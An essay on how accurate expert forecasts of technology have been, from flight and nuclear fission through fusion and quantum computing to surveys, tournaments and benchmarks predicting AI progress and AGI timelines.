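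Their forecast was much too early, but Wilbur's looked doubtful within a fortnight. On 13 January 1908 Henri Farman made the first officially recognised circular flight of more than a kilometre in Europe. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* also records the flight. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in 1909. Someone might still defend Wilbur by arguing that the French had heard too much about his machine for their solution to be independent. A clearer question would have prevented this kind of dispute. In any case, Wilbur knew more about flight than anyone else alive, but he couldn't predict how quickly his rivals would progress.

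### Moonshine and a remote possibility

At a British Association meeting on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion on changing one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) reported the discussion. According to The Times, Rutherford said that firing accelerated protons at atoms was a poor and inefficient way to get energy, and that anyone who looked to such transformations for power was talking moonshine. A proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but so few hit one that the process used more energy than it produced. The popular version of his remark is broader, and has him calling atomic energy itself "moonshine".

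Two days after the speech, the claim appeared in print without its limits. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a short cable in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, said only that experiments had shown the hope of releasing nature's energy to be moonshine.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and was annoyed by it. American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his reply to the following day, 12 September, when he thought of the chain reaction while walking through Bloomsbury. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them as they repel protons. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei, and so on. After n steps the number of nuclei splitting is

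2ⁿ

and after 80 steps it is about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Nobody has to accelerate anything after the start, so Rutherford's objection about wasted protons doesn't apply.

Rutherford's calculation was correct for the method he had in mind, and Newcomb's law was correct for machines of one design. If either man meant the broad claim, his error was to assume that because one method failed, all would. Szilard's idea was also incomplete as a forecast. He had no element that would work, and he suspected beryllium, according to *Leo Szilard*, a profile from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that uranium splits, which gave him the element he needed. Even then Szilard thought that nuclear power would be too expensive, though power stations were running on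 it by the mid-1950s.

Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter on neutrons, heard about Szilard's hopes in New York in early 1939. According to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons and make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if people may die of it. On 2 December 1942, Fermi ran the first man-made chain reaction in Chicago.

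Since the event happened, Fermi's forecast has a Brier score of

(0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

and a forecast of 1%, which is closer to what most people would understand by "remote", would have scored 0.98. Both are bad, and on a single question the gap looks fairly small. Suppose Fermi had given 10% to ten unrelated possibilities and one had come about. His average would be 0.09, with perfect calibration. Someone who said 1% each time would average 0.098. The Brier score hardly separates the two, yet a government deciding whether to prepare for an atomic bomb would want to know whether the chance was one in ten or one in a hundred.

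The errors in these cases do not sort by profession.

| Forecaster | Training | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Newcomb | mathematics and astronomy | 1903: no practical flying machine without a new substance or force | the Wrights flew that December |
| Wilbur Wright | no university training; builder | 1901: no flight for fifty years | he and his brother flew in two years |
| Octave Chanute | civil engineering | 1901: "some hope" of eventual flight for limited purposes | flight came in two years |
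| Ernest Rutherford | physics | 1933: power from transforming atoms is "moonshine" | a chain reaction worked nine years later |
| Leo Szilard | engineering, then physics | 1933: a chain reaction is possible with the right element | it worked, with uranium |
| Enrico Fermi | physics | 1939: a 10% chance of a chain reaction | he achieved one in 1942 |

A mathematician and a builder made forecasts about flight within weeks of each other, and both were too pessimistic. Szilard did best on fission, but he had studied engineering in Budapest and Berlin before he turned to physics, so he could be counted as either an engineer or a physicist. Two leading physicists thought nuclear power was unlikely, while a third came up with the idea for it. If there is a pattern, it's that the pessimists had examined a particular method closely, but six people are too few to establish that.

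### Objections to the famous cases

Yudkowsky used these stories to argue that a technology can look decades away until it arrives, and the philosopher Toby Ord used them in *The Precipice* to warn against risking lives on an eminent scientist's denial. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird (2020) agreed with most of their conclusions but thought the cases were weaker than they sound.

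We know of Wright's remark only from his own later account. He may have invented it to make the achievement more impressive, unknowingly embellished it over time, or said it out of frustration without believing it. The differing versions and the lecture he gave soon afterwards are consistent with any of these. If Fermi meant 10%, he may have been perfectly calibrated, and the one-in-ten case happened. Rutherford's speech helped to bring about the discovery that refuted it, and there is even a suggestion that he was hiding his real view because he foresaw a weapon. Aird looked up two quotations, taken from a popular list, from other scientists who supposedly ruled out flight. One appeared to be genuine, but he found the other only on inspirational web pages that gave no source.

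One commenter under the post objected that technology is even harder to predict than Ord and Yudkowsky claimed if a dismissive speech can provoke somebody to make the discovery the next day. Aird partly accepted this. Another commenter thought it made no difference whether Fermi's forecast was wrong or only badly worded, because listeners who hear "remote possibility" are misled either way. Aird replied that the remedies differ, because asking for a number fixes bad wording, as it did when Rabi asked, but may make a bad estimate more persuasive.

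A third commenter suspected that anyone who looks hard enough will find an excuse for any failed forecast, and that these cases are no more flawed than the average twentieth-century prediction. The warning about excuses seems right, but it doesn't help estimate how often experts fail, because nobody chose the cases at random.

Aird considered the selection of cases the most important problem, and it also led Muehlhauser to withdraw his charge of overconfidence. Writers who looked for failures would have found a handful whether experts were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that even hand-picked cases are informative when the set they come from is small. If history contains only about a hundred technologies as important as aircraft and nuclear weapons, and both of these surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of such technologies did. His figure is a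 useful lower limit for the risk of surprise, but it doesn't show which experts to trust.

### Fusion, where the early dates failed

The fission forecasts were all too pessimistic, while the famous mistakes about fusion were too optimistic. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a method of "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. He too had studied engineering before physics.

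Researchers at Los Alamos produced small numbers of controlled fusion reactions in 1958, which might fulfil Bhabha's forecast on a very generous reading. But he went on to say that the world would then have solved its energy problems for ever, so he plainly meant useful power. In December 2022, an experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California became the first in a laboratory to release more energy from fusion than the lasers had delivered to the target. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel gave off 3.15, though the equipment drew about 300 from the grid.

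Bhabha was off by nearly half a century even on that limited goal. If he meant twenty years as a median and assumed a constant yearly chance, his forecast implied about a 10% chance of a wait of 67 years or more, which would make him unlucky or somewhat overconfident. If he meant that success within twenty years was nearly certain, he was badly wrong.

American planners were more careful in 1976. The Energy Research and Development Administration, the US agency then responsible for fusion, published a plan with five schedules for different levels of funding from Congress. At the highest level the planners thought useful, a demonstration power plant would run in 1990. Three lower levels moved the date to 1993, 1998 and 2005. The planners gave no date for the lowest level, which reproductions of the plan's chart usually label "fusion never".

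US spending, adjusted for inflation, later fell below the lowest line, so the four dated forecasts were never tested, and the undated one can't be proved wrong. The plan shows that the planners thought money was the only obstacle, though supporters of fusion sometimes cite it as proof that they were right. The planners assumed the remaining work would be laborious but predictable. In the early 1980s, however, researchers found that the hotter they made their plasmas, the faster the heat leaked out. More money would have bought more experiments on that problem, but nobody can say how many it would have taken to solve it.

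Lawrence Lidsky, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT and a senior member of its fusion centre, attacked the goal from another side in *The Trouble with Fusion* (1983). His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The easiest fuel, deuterium and tritium, releases about 80% of its energy as fast neutrons.
2. The neutrons damage the reactor's inner wall and make it radioactive.
3. All the power has to pass through that wall, which limits how much a given volume can produce.
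4. A fusion reactor must therefore be larger and more complicated than a fission reactor of the same power.
5. Electricity companies won't buy a machine that costs more and breaks down more often.

This forecast is about whether customers will want the technology, so physicists could meet every scientific target without refuting it. Its weak point is the inference that the machines will be expensive because they are large, since stronger magnets allow smaller machines and several companies are now relying on them. The argument will remain untested until someone builds a plant.

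In 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is due to begin running on deuterium and tritium in 2039 under the schedule its managers announced in 2024. Private companies give earlier dates. Engineers as well as physicists have been optimistic about fusion. The 1976 plan was an engineering schedule, with tasks and budgets, under which a demonstration plant could run in fourteen years.

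### Quantum computing

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. A large enough one could break much of the encryption that protects the internet, and banks want to know when that might happen. Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that serves the financial industry, has published a yearly *Quantum Threat Timeline Report*. For each report, Michele Mosca, a mathematician, and Marco Piani, a physicist, ask a panel of specialists how likely it is that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048, a standard form of encryption, in 24 hours or less.

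This question is much better than Bhabha's because it has a definite test and the experts give probabilities for several dates. They choose from bands such as "less than 5%" or "about 50%", so Mosca and Piani report two averages, one using the cautious end of each band and the other using the optimistic end.

In 2019 about half of the 22 experts thought there was at least an even chance within fifteen years, or by 2034. In the 2024 edition the average chance within ten years was between 19% and 34%. A year later the average was between 28% and 49% for ten years and between 51% and 70% for fifteen.

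The ten-year figure rises partly because each survey's ten-year window ends later than the last one's. In the 2025 answers, the chance grows by four to five percentage points for each extra year, so a panel that hadn't changed its mind would have raised its ten-year figure by about that much. The actual rise was 9 points on the cautious reading and 15 on the optimistic one, so the experts brought their dates forward by roughly one to three years. But their view of the mid-2030s has changed little since 2019. The panel's membership also changes from year to year, which may explain some of the movement.

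Some of the progress since 2019 came from lower estimates of how many qubits are needed, rather than from better machines. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million qubits of realistic quality. In 2025 Gidney reduced this to under a million, if the machine could run for several days, which is longer than the panel's 24 hours. A physicist who based a forecast on the number of qubits would have to revise the date even if the hardware had not changed.

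So far only the shortest forecasts have come due. In 2019 most of the panel put the chance of a quantum computer breaking RSA-2048 within five years below 1%, and nobody had broken it by 2024. A person who answered "no" to every question would have done as well. Mosca and Piani pool the answers, and their headline results don't compare physicists with engineers or mathematicians.

Mikhail Dyakonov, a theoretical physicist at Montpellier and a well-known sceptic, expects no useful quantum computer in the foreseeable future. He explained why in *The Case Against Quantum Computing* (2018), written for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. A useful machine needs at least a thousand qubits, and describing the state of N qubits takes 2^N continuously varying quantities. For a thousand qubits, that is about 10³⁰⁰ quantities, vastly more than the number of particles in the visible universe. Dyakonov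 doesn't believe that anyone will learn to control so many.

The usual reply to Dyakonov is that nobody has to control the 2^1000 parameters one by one. A thousand tossed coins also have 2^1000 possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and people can toss them without controlling each probability. Quantum error correction checks a limited number of combined properties and corrects the errors they reveal, so the size of the number isn't an obstacle in itself. It is a fair question whether engineers can make the corrections work in a machine with a million parts, and Dyakonov may yet be right about the date for reasons other than the one he stressed.

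Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University, has a more testable objection. Error correction spreads one unit of information over many qubits, and it helps only if each qubit's error rate is below a threshold. Above the threshold, extra qubits add more errors than they remove. Kalai argues that small, noisy machines have too little computing power to create good error-correcting codes, so engineers will never get far enough below the threshold to build large quantum computers.

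In December 2024 a team at Google reported that it had crossed the threshold. Each time it enlarged its code, from a grid of 3 by 3 data qubits to 5 by 5 and then 7 by 7, the error rate fell by about half. If other groups repeat this with larger codes, Kalai's central prediction fails. He has questioned Google's claims and asked for closer scrutiny of its data. To his credit, he stated more clearly than Newcomb or Dyakonov did what result would count against him.

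The sceptics here are a physicist and a mathematician, but Troyer and Martinis, who expected a machine to come sooner or later, are also physicists, and Mosca is also a mathematician.

### Samples that nobody chose for their failures

These forecasts are all famous, often for being wrong. A fairer test would be to score every forecast on a list made in advance.

In 1967 Herman Kahn, who had trained as a physicist, and Anthony Wiener, a lawyer, published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had judges decide which of them had appeared in time. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

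If "very likely" means about 80%, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated about computers and badly overconfident about everything else. Their training can't explain the difference, because the same two people made both sets of forecasts. Albright attributes it to the steady trends in computing cost and capacity, which forecasters could extrapolate. Most of the other innovations did not follow such trends.

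Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found a similar division in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment armies would have by about 2020, and assessors rated how far each had come true, using only open sources. Accuracy was high overall, and higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as weapons. Kott and Perconti both worked at the US Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in finding that long-range forecasts are worth paying for. Partial credit also inflates the score of a forecast that was right about the device but wrong about the date.

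Dan Luu, a software engineer, used a stricter rule in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He scored the published predictions of well-known futurists and a few other public forecasters, and counted a prediction as correct only if it came true within the stated time. He left out anyone too vague to score. Most of the futurists got 10% or less right, including two physicists, Michio Kaku (3%) and Gerard O'Neill (0%). The best results came from a programmer writing about his own industry and an economist who made bets. Luu thought the successful forecasters mostly knew their subject in detail instead of applying one general idea to everything.

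| Sample | Scoring rule | Result | Sorted by training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations forecast in 1967 (Albright) | judges decided whether each had appeared by 2000 | about 80% right in computing and communications, under half in other fields | no |
| Military forecasts from the 1990s (Kott and Perconti) | assessors rated how far each had come true | high accuracy, best for information technology | no |
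| Well-known futurists and a few others (Luu) | right only if it happened within the stated time | mostly 10% or less for the futurists | no |

The percentages can't be compared across rows, because bold predictions score worse than safe ones and Luu marks down predictions that came true late, which a more lenient judge would accept. The two physicists Luu scored also wrote about space travel, medicine and the economy, so their scores are poor evidence of how well physicists predict developments in physics.

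In a larger comparison, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye and colleagues tested nine features of technology forecasts and found that only two clearly affected accuracy. Short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones, and quantitative methods such as extending a trend did better than qualitative ones. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, since more of the events in their forecasts eventually did, but extending trends gave more accurate dates. Wilbur Wright would fit that finding quite well, since by his own account he never stopped believing that men would fly.

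## The record of forecasts about AI

People have been forecasting AI since at least 1950, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. The early forecasts of human-level machines were wrong. Later forecasters often set dates too early for products such as self-driving cars, and too late for the examinations and mathematics problems that language models went on to solve. Forecasts that put general AI in the 2030s or beyond cannot be scored yet.

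### Human-level machines by the end of the century

The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. No program had done this convincingly by 2000. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported that people who chatted with GPT-4 for five minutes took it for a human 54% of the time, so Turing's predicted date was about 25 years too early.

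Herbert Simon, who had trained as a political scientist, helped to found AI research. In 1958 he and Allen Newell, who had studied physics and mathematics, predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and by 1985 they could not. Marvin Minsky, a mathematician, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

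These forecasts are famous because they failed, and a poll from the same period found more cautious views. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists whether a machine would be as intelligent as an adult human in 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. The median answer was fifty years, and only about a quarter chose twenty or less. The twenty-year forecasts had failed by 1992. By most definitions fifty years was too early as well, because in 2022 language models could write fluent prose but couldn't do most human jobs. But Michie didn't ask for probabilities, so some people who chose fifty years may have meant only that there was an even chance by then.

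### A misread spreadsheet

To judge AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Many people have cited this as evidence that knowing about AI doesn't help anyone predict when human-level AI will arrive.

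They also wrote that physicists and mathematicians, however good they are in their own fields, will generally be no more accurate about AI than anyone else. They cited a book by Kahneman for this but gave no data on either profession.

Katja Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison of experts and non-experts depended on a mistake. The public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Eight columns recorded how the person had arrived at a date, such as by extending a trend or by a philosophical argument. The column headed "expert authority" seems to have marked dates that experts gave from intuition, without further reasons, and dates that non-experts took from experts. It contained 62 predictions, exactly the number that Armstrong and Sotala's paper attributes to experts, and the other 33 match the paper's non-experts.

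An expert who gave a reason for a date therefore counted as a non-expert. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were among five people who appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding came from an error, and Sotala suggested this explanation. Grace saw only about ten labels that were obviously doubtful as a guide to expertise, so the labels weren't random, but she didn't think they were good enough to support a conclusion about experts.

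Armstrong then sorted the predictions made since 2000 into four groups of people.

| Who made the prediction | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups no longer look alike, but they are very small. Groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions would produce both these percentages and Armstrong's overall figures. If those sizes are right, the 13% in the last row is one prediction out of eight. The gap between the two groups of researchers could easily be chance.

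Even a real gap between the groups wouldn't show which was more accurate. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts called the original finding doubtful and guessed that a field's median predicted dates are around two decades earlier because optimists are more likely to enter it.

Several of the paper's other results don't depend on who was an expert. Predictions often differed by fifty years, so many must be wrong by decades, although their median could still be informative. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years away. The predictions gave little support to the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

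The comparison with failed predictions would be weak even with correct labels. The 15 failed predictions came from the same 95 predictions, so some resemblance was inevitable. Also, a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which excludes most long-range predictions.

In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues quote the original sentence about experts, non-experts and failed predictions without mentioning the error, which Grace had explained ten years earlier. Their main argument in that passage, that nobody can check forecasts of AGI before it arrives, doesn't depend on the quotation.

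### Forecasts that were too early

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that medical schools should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both dates have passed. Programs can match specialists at detecting some conditions in images, but radiologists also choose scans, talk to other doctors and carry out procedures. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had over 400 radiologists, about 55% more than in 2016. That year Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

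People trained in each of the three fields gave early dates for self-driving cars. Sergey Brin of Google, who has a degree in mathematics and computer science, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In 2015 the engineer Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence four and a half years later. In April 2019 Elon Musk, who has degrees in physics and economics, said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

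Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had forecast. Tesla didn't begin carrying passengers in robotaxis until 2025, and then only in a few cars with an employee on board. All three men had a commercial interest in predicting early dates, so their errors are poor evidence of how well their professions forecast.

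Rodney Brooks, who studied pure mathematics before computer science, was too pessimistic about driverless taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no such service in a big American city would let passengers choose any pickup point and destination, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks has pointed out that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck, so he could argue that the forecast stands.

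Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published a more detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In its scenario, an AI company builds a system that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, and a superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. It judged that most of the qualitative ones were on schedule, and that the quantities it could measure had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

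If the whole schedule stretched by the same ratio, the superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028 and the superintelligence in the spring of 2029. But the authors were assessing their own forecasts, and a single figure for pace doesn't show the large differences between the measures. The scenario's central dates haven't arrived yet. Sarma and colleagues note that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had already moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

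### Milestones in the surveys of researchers

In their first survey, in 2016, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. Some of the forecasts were too early and others too late. The researchers expected a program to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds in about three years, but people were still beating the best programs well after 2019. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in about six years, but robots were still much slower in 2022. However, they thought AI would take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics examination for American and Canadian undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90.

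A list of this kind makes researchers look too pessimistic, because any task with a median date of 2050 that has already been done was done early. A fairer method is to take the probability researchers gave for each task being done by a date that has now passed, and to score every task, including those still undone. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) uses this method. The researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be done by early 2023, and the paper counts 10 as done. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Their score would have been worse if they had put every task 1.5 times as far off, or closer by the same factor.

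The researchers were therefore about right on the overall pace, but much worse at judging which tasks would come first. Someone who knew that 10 of the 32 would happen, but not which ones, could have given each a probability of 31% and also scored about 0.21.

Researchers' forecasts have been less accurate since then. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), those who answered the next survey, in mid-2022, expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer easily googled questions better than an expert. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. It could already write a passable essay, but it often made things up, so whether its answers were better than an expert's depended on the question.

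Professional forecasters were similarly surprised. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest to predict how well AI would do on several tests by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students, the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. On a test of whether image recognition could withstand deliberate tampering, though, they expected about 70% and the result was 67%.

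A range too narrow to include 50.3% is an example of overprecision, but the website was partly responsible because it limited how wide a range people could enter. One contestant thought this limit might explain his miss on MMLU, but not the one on MATH. He said the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that forecasters again underestimated progress in Steinhardt's contest for 2023, and that experts underestimated it even more. In a larger tournament that began in 2022, experts were more accurate than professional forecasters on the same kind of question.

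### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast developments in AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and disease. They first answered alone, then joined teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Participants could win prizes for giving good reasons as well as for accuracy.

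The institute's publications differ on how many superforecasters and experts took part. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Rose Hadshar reverses the two numbers. Williams's numbers must be correct, because Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering a question about AI.

"Expert" covered a wide range of people. About 30 of them specialised in AI, and eight of the 14 specialists in biological risk were graduate students. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so Williams warns against treating the biological specialists as typical of their field. The same caution seems sensible for the AI specialists.

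The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on questions in the experts' own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

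But on average, neither group's members beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

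On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened on four questions. (QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts.)

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Result on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Result on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
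| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The two averages cover only these four forecasts, though people sometimes quote them as if they described all the tournament's AI forecasts. If each figure counts as one forecast of a yes/no event, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are much worse than the score from always forecasting 50%. The four outcomes also share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

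The AI experts may have been less surprised because they knew more about AI, or because they were more optimistic. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* mentions that they generally expected capabilities somewhat sooner than other participants. The climate experts were also optimistic, which made them less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

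If specialists generally expect faster progress in their own field than outsiders do, their forecasts will look better than outsiders' when the field speeds up and worse when it stalls. Two fields are too few to establish this, but it would fit the tournament's overall result, in which experts were more accurate on AI but not as a whole.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The Forecasting Research Institute also examined whether the most accurate participants agreed about the distant future. Experts on AI had put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters had put it at 0.38%. The most accurate forecasters did not cluster around either figure, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero.

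This doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. A study with 169 participants has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.22 and could easily miss a weaker one. Accuracy on at most 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real correlation look smaller than it is. If half the variation in people's scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.21.

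Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that the participants in the same tournament who were most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The worried participants may also have expected the danger to come late. In either case, their short-run forecasts differed too little from other people's for early results to show who was right.

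The institute couldn't wait for the answers to questions about the years beyond 2030, so it rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk, and Hadshar considers whether their forecasts deserve more weight. One reason she gives for doubt is that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

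More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped run the 2012–13 poll, will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Mathematicians on AI mathematics

Mathematicians have had several chances to forecast how soon AI would do their work. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI released a set of problems called FrontierMath, of which the best models could then solve fewer than 2%. Epoch AI asked leading mathematicians for their views on examples from the set. Terence Tao thought AI would take at least several years to solve the problems. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge said that getting even one right would be well beyond what AI could then do.

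About a quarter of the problems resembled Olympiad or undergraduate problems, half were at graduate level, and a quarter were like those an early-career researcher faces. If Epoch showed Tao and Gowers mainly the hardest of these three tiers, as its staff later indicated, their remarks don't apply to the rest of the set.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. A model could reach 25% without solving a single problem from the hardest tier, so the score did not by itself refute the mathematicians, though many people took it that way. Sarma and colleagues also report that OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which the contributing mathematicians hadn't known. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public the following spring solved about 10% when Epoch tested it.

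In early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano, an AI researcher who studied mathematics and had won a silver medal at the Olympiad himself, put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky, who has no degree, put it at 16% or more. An AI reached the gold-medal standard at the July 2025 Olympiad, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though both men had thought the result unlikely.

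In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a far harder task than solving a test problem with a known answer. Two years had passed since Tao's forecast of "several years" for FrontierMath. His later guess that AI would help prove the hypothesis in 2050 was about 24 years too late.

AI researchers had made almost the same mistake. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, their median estimate was 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which also points to 2050. If the chance of success is the same every year, a median of 27 years implies about a 7% probability of success within three years. The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could build, in less than a year, a system to do it, so the researchers missed by slightly more than the date of the proof suggests.

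The main doubt is whether the proof meets the survey's description, which depends on how much of the credit belongs to Claude rather than Alpöge.

An easier-sounding milestone may not have been reached yet. The researchers gave a median forecast of 22 years for AI to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish today. The full wording in the earlier surveys required a machine to choose the theorems and prove them routinely and on its own. One famous proof wouldn't meet that standard, so a machine could reach the harder-sounding goal first.

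The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has a short record, because it began in 2025 and many of its questions run to 2030 or later. On an early question, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially to solve one, by 2040. If the yearly chance is constant, that is about 6% a year, or less than 10% by November 2026. The panel's wording is easier to satisfy than the 2023 survey's, because substantial help is enough. One event to which the panel gave a low probability is weak evidence against its calibration, but the error is in the same direction as those of the tournament and the survey.

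Christian Szegedy, who has a doctorate in mathematics and worked on AI at Google, had publicly predicted that AI would match the best mathematicians by 2026. His prediction was much closer than Tao's, though one proof doesn't show that a model can do everything a leading mathematician does. Because Szegedy was building these systems, he may have known more about them, or been more optimistic, than mathematicians who were not.

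### From benchmarks to general AI

Forecasters who keep underestimating AI on tests should expect general AI sooner only if the same thing drives both test results and the arrival of general AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that a surprisingly good test result is four times as likely if it is fast. Seeing such a result should raise her probability of fast progress from 50% to 80%. Her median date for general AI should then move much closer if she thinks it will arrive once such progress has gone far enough, but hardly at all if she thinks it needs an idea unrelated to the tests.

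AI researchers' answers suggest that they don't see a simple link between progress on specific tasks and the arrival of HLMI. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but their dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year closer on average, and 11 of the 32 moved further away. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a date three years off can't move 13 years closer. Still, readers can infer little from a shift in the HLMI date about what researchers expect of particular systems.

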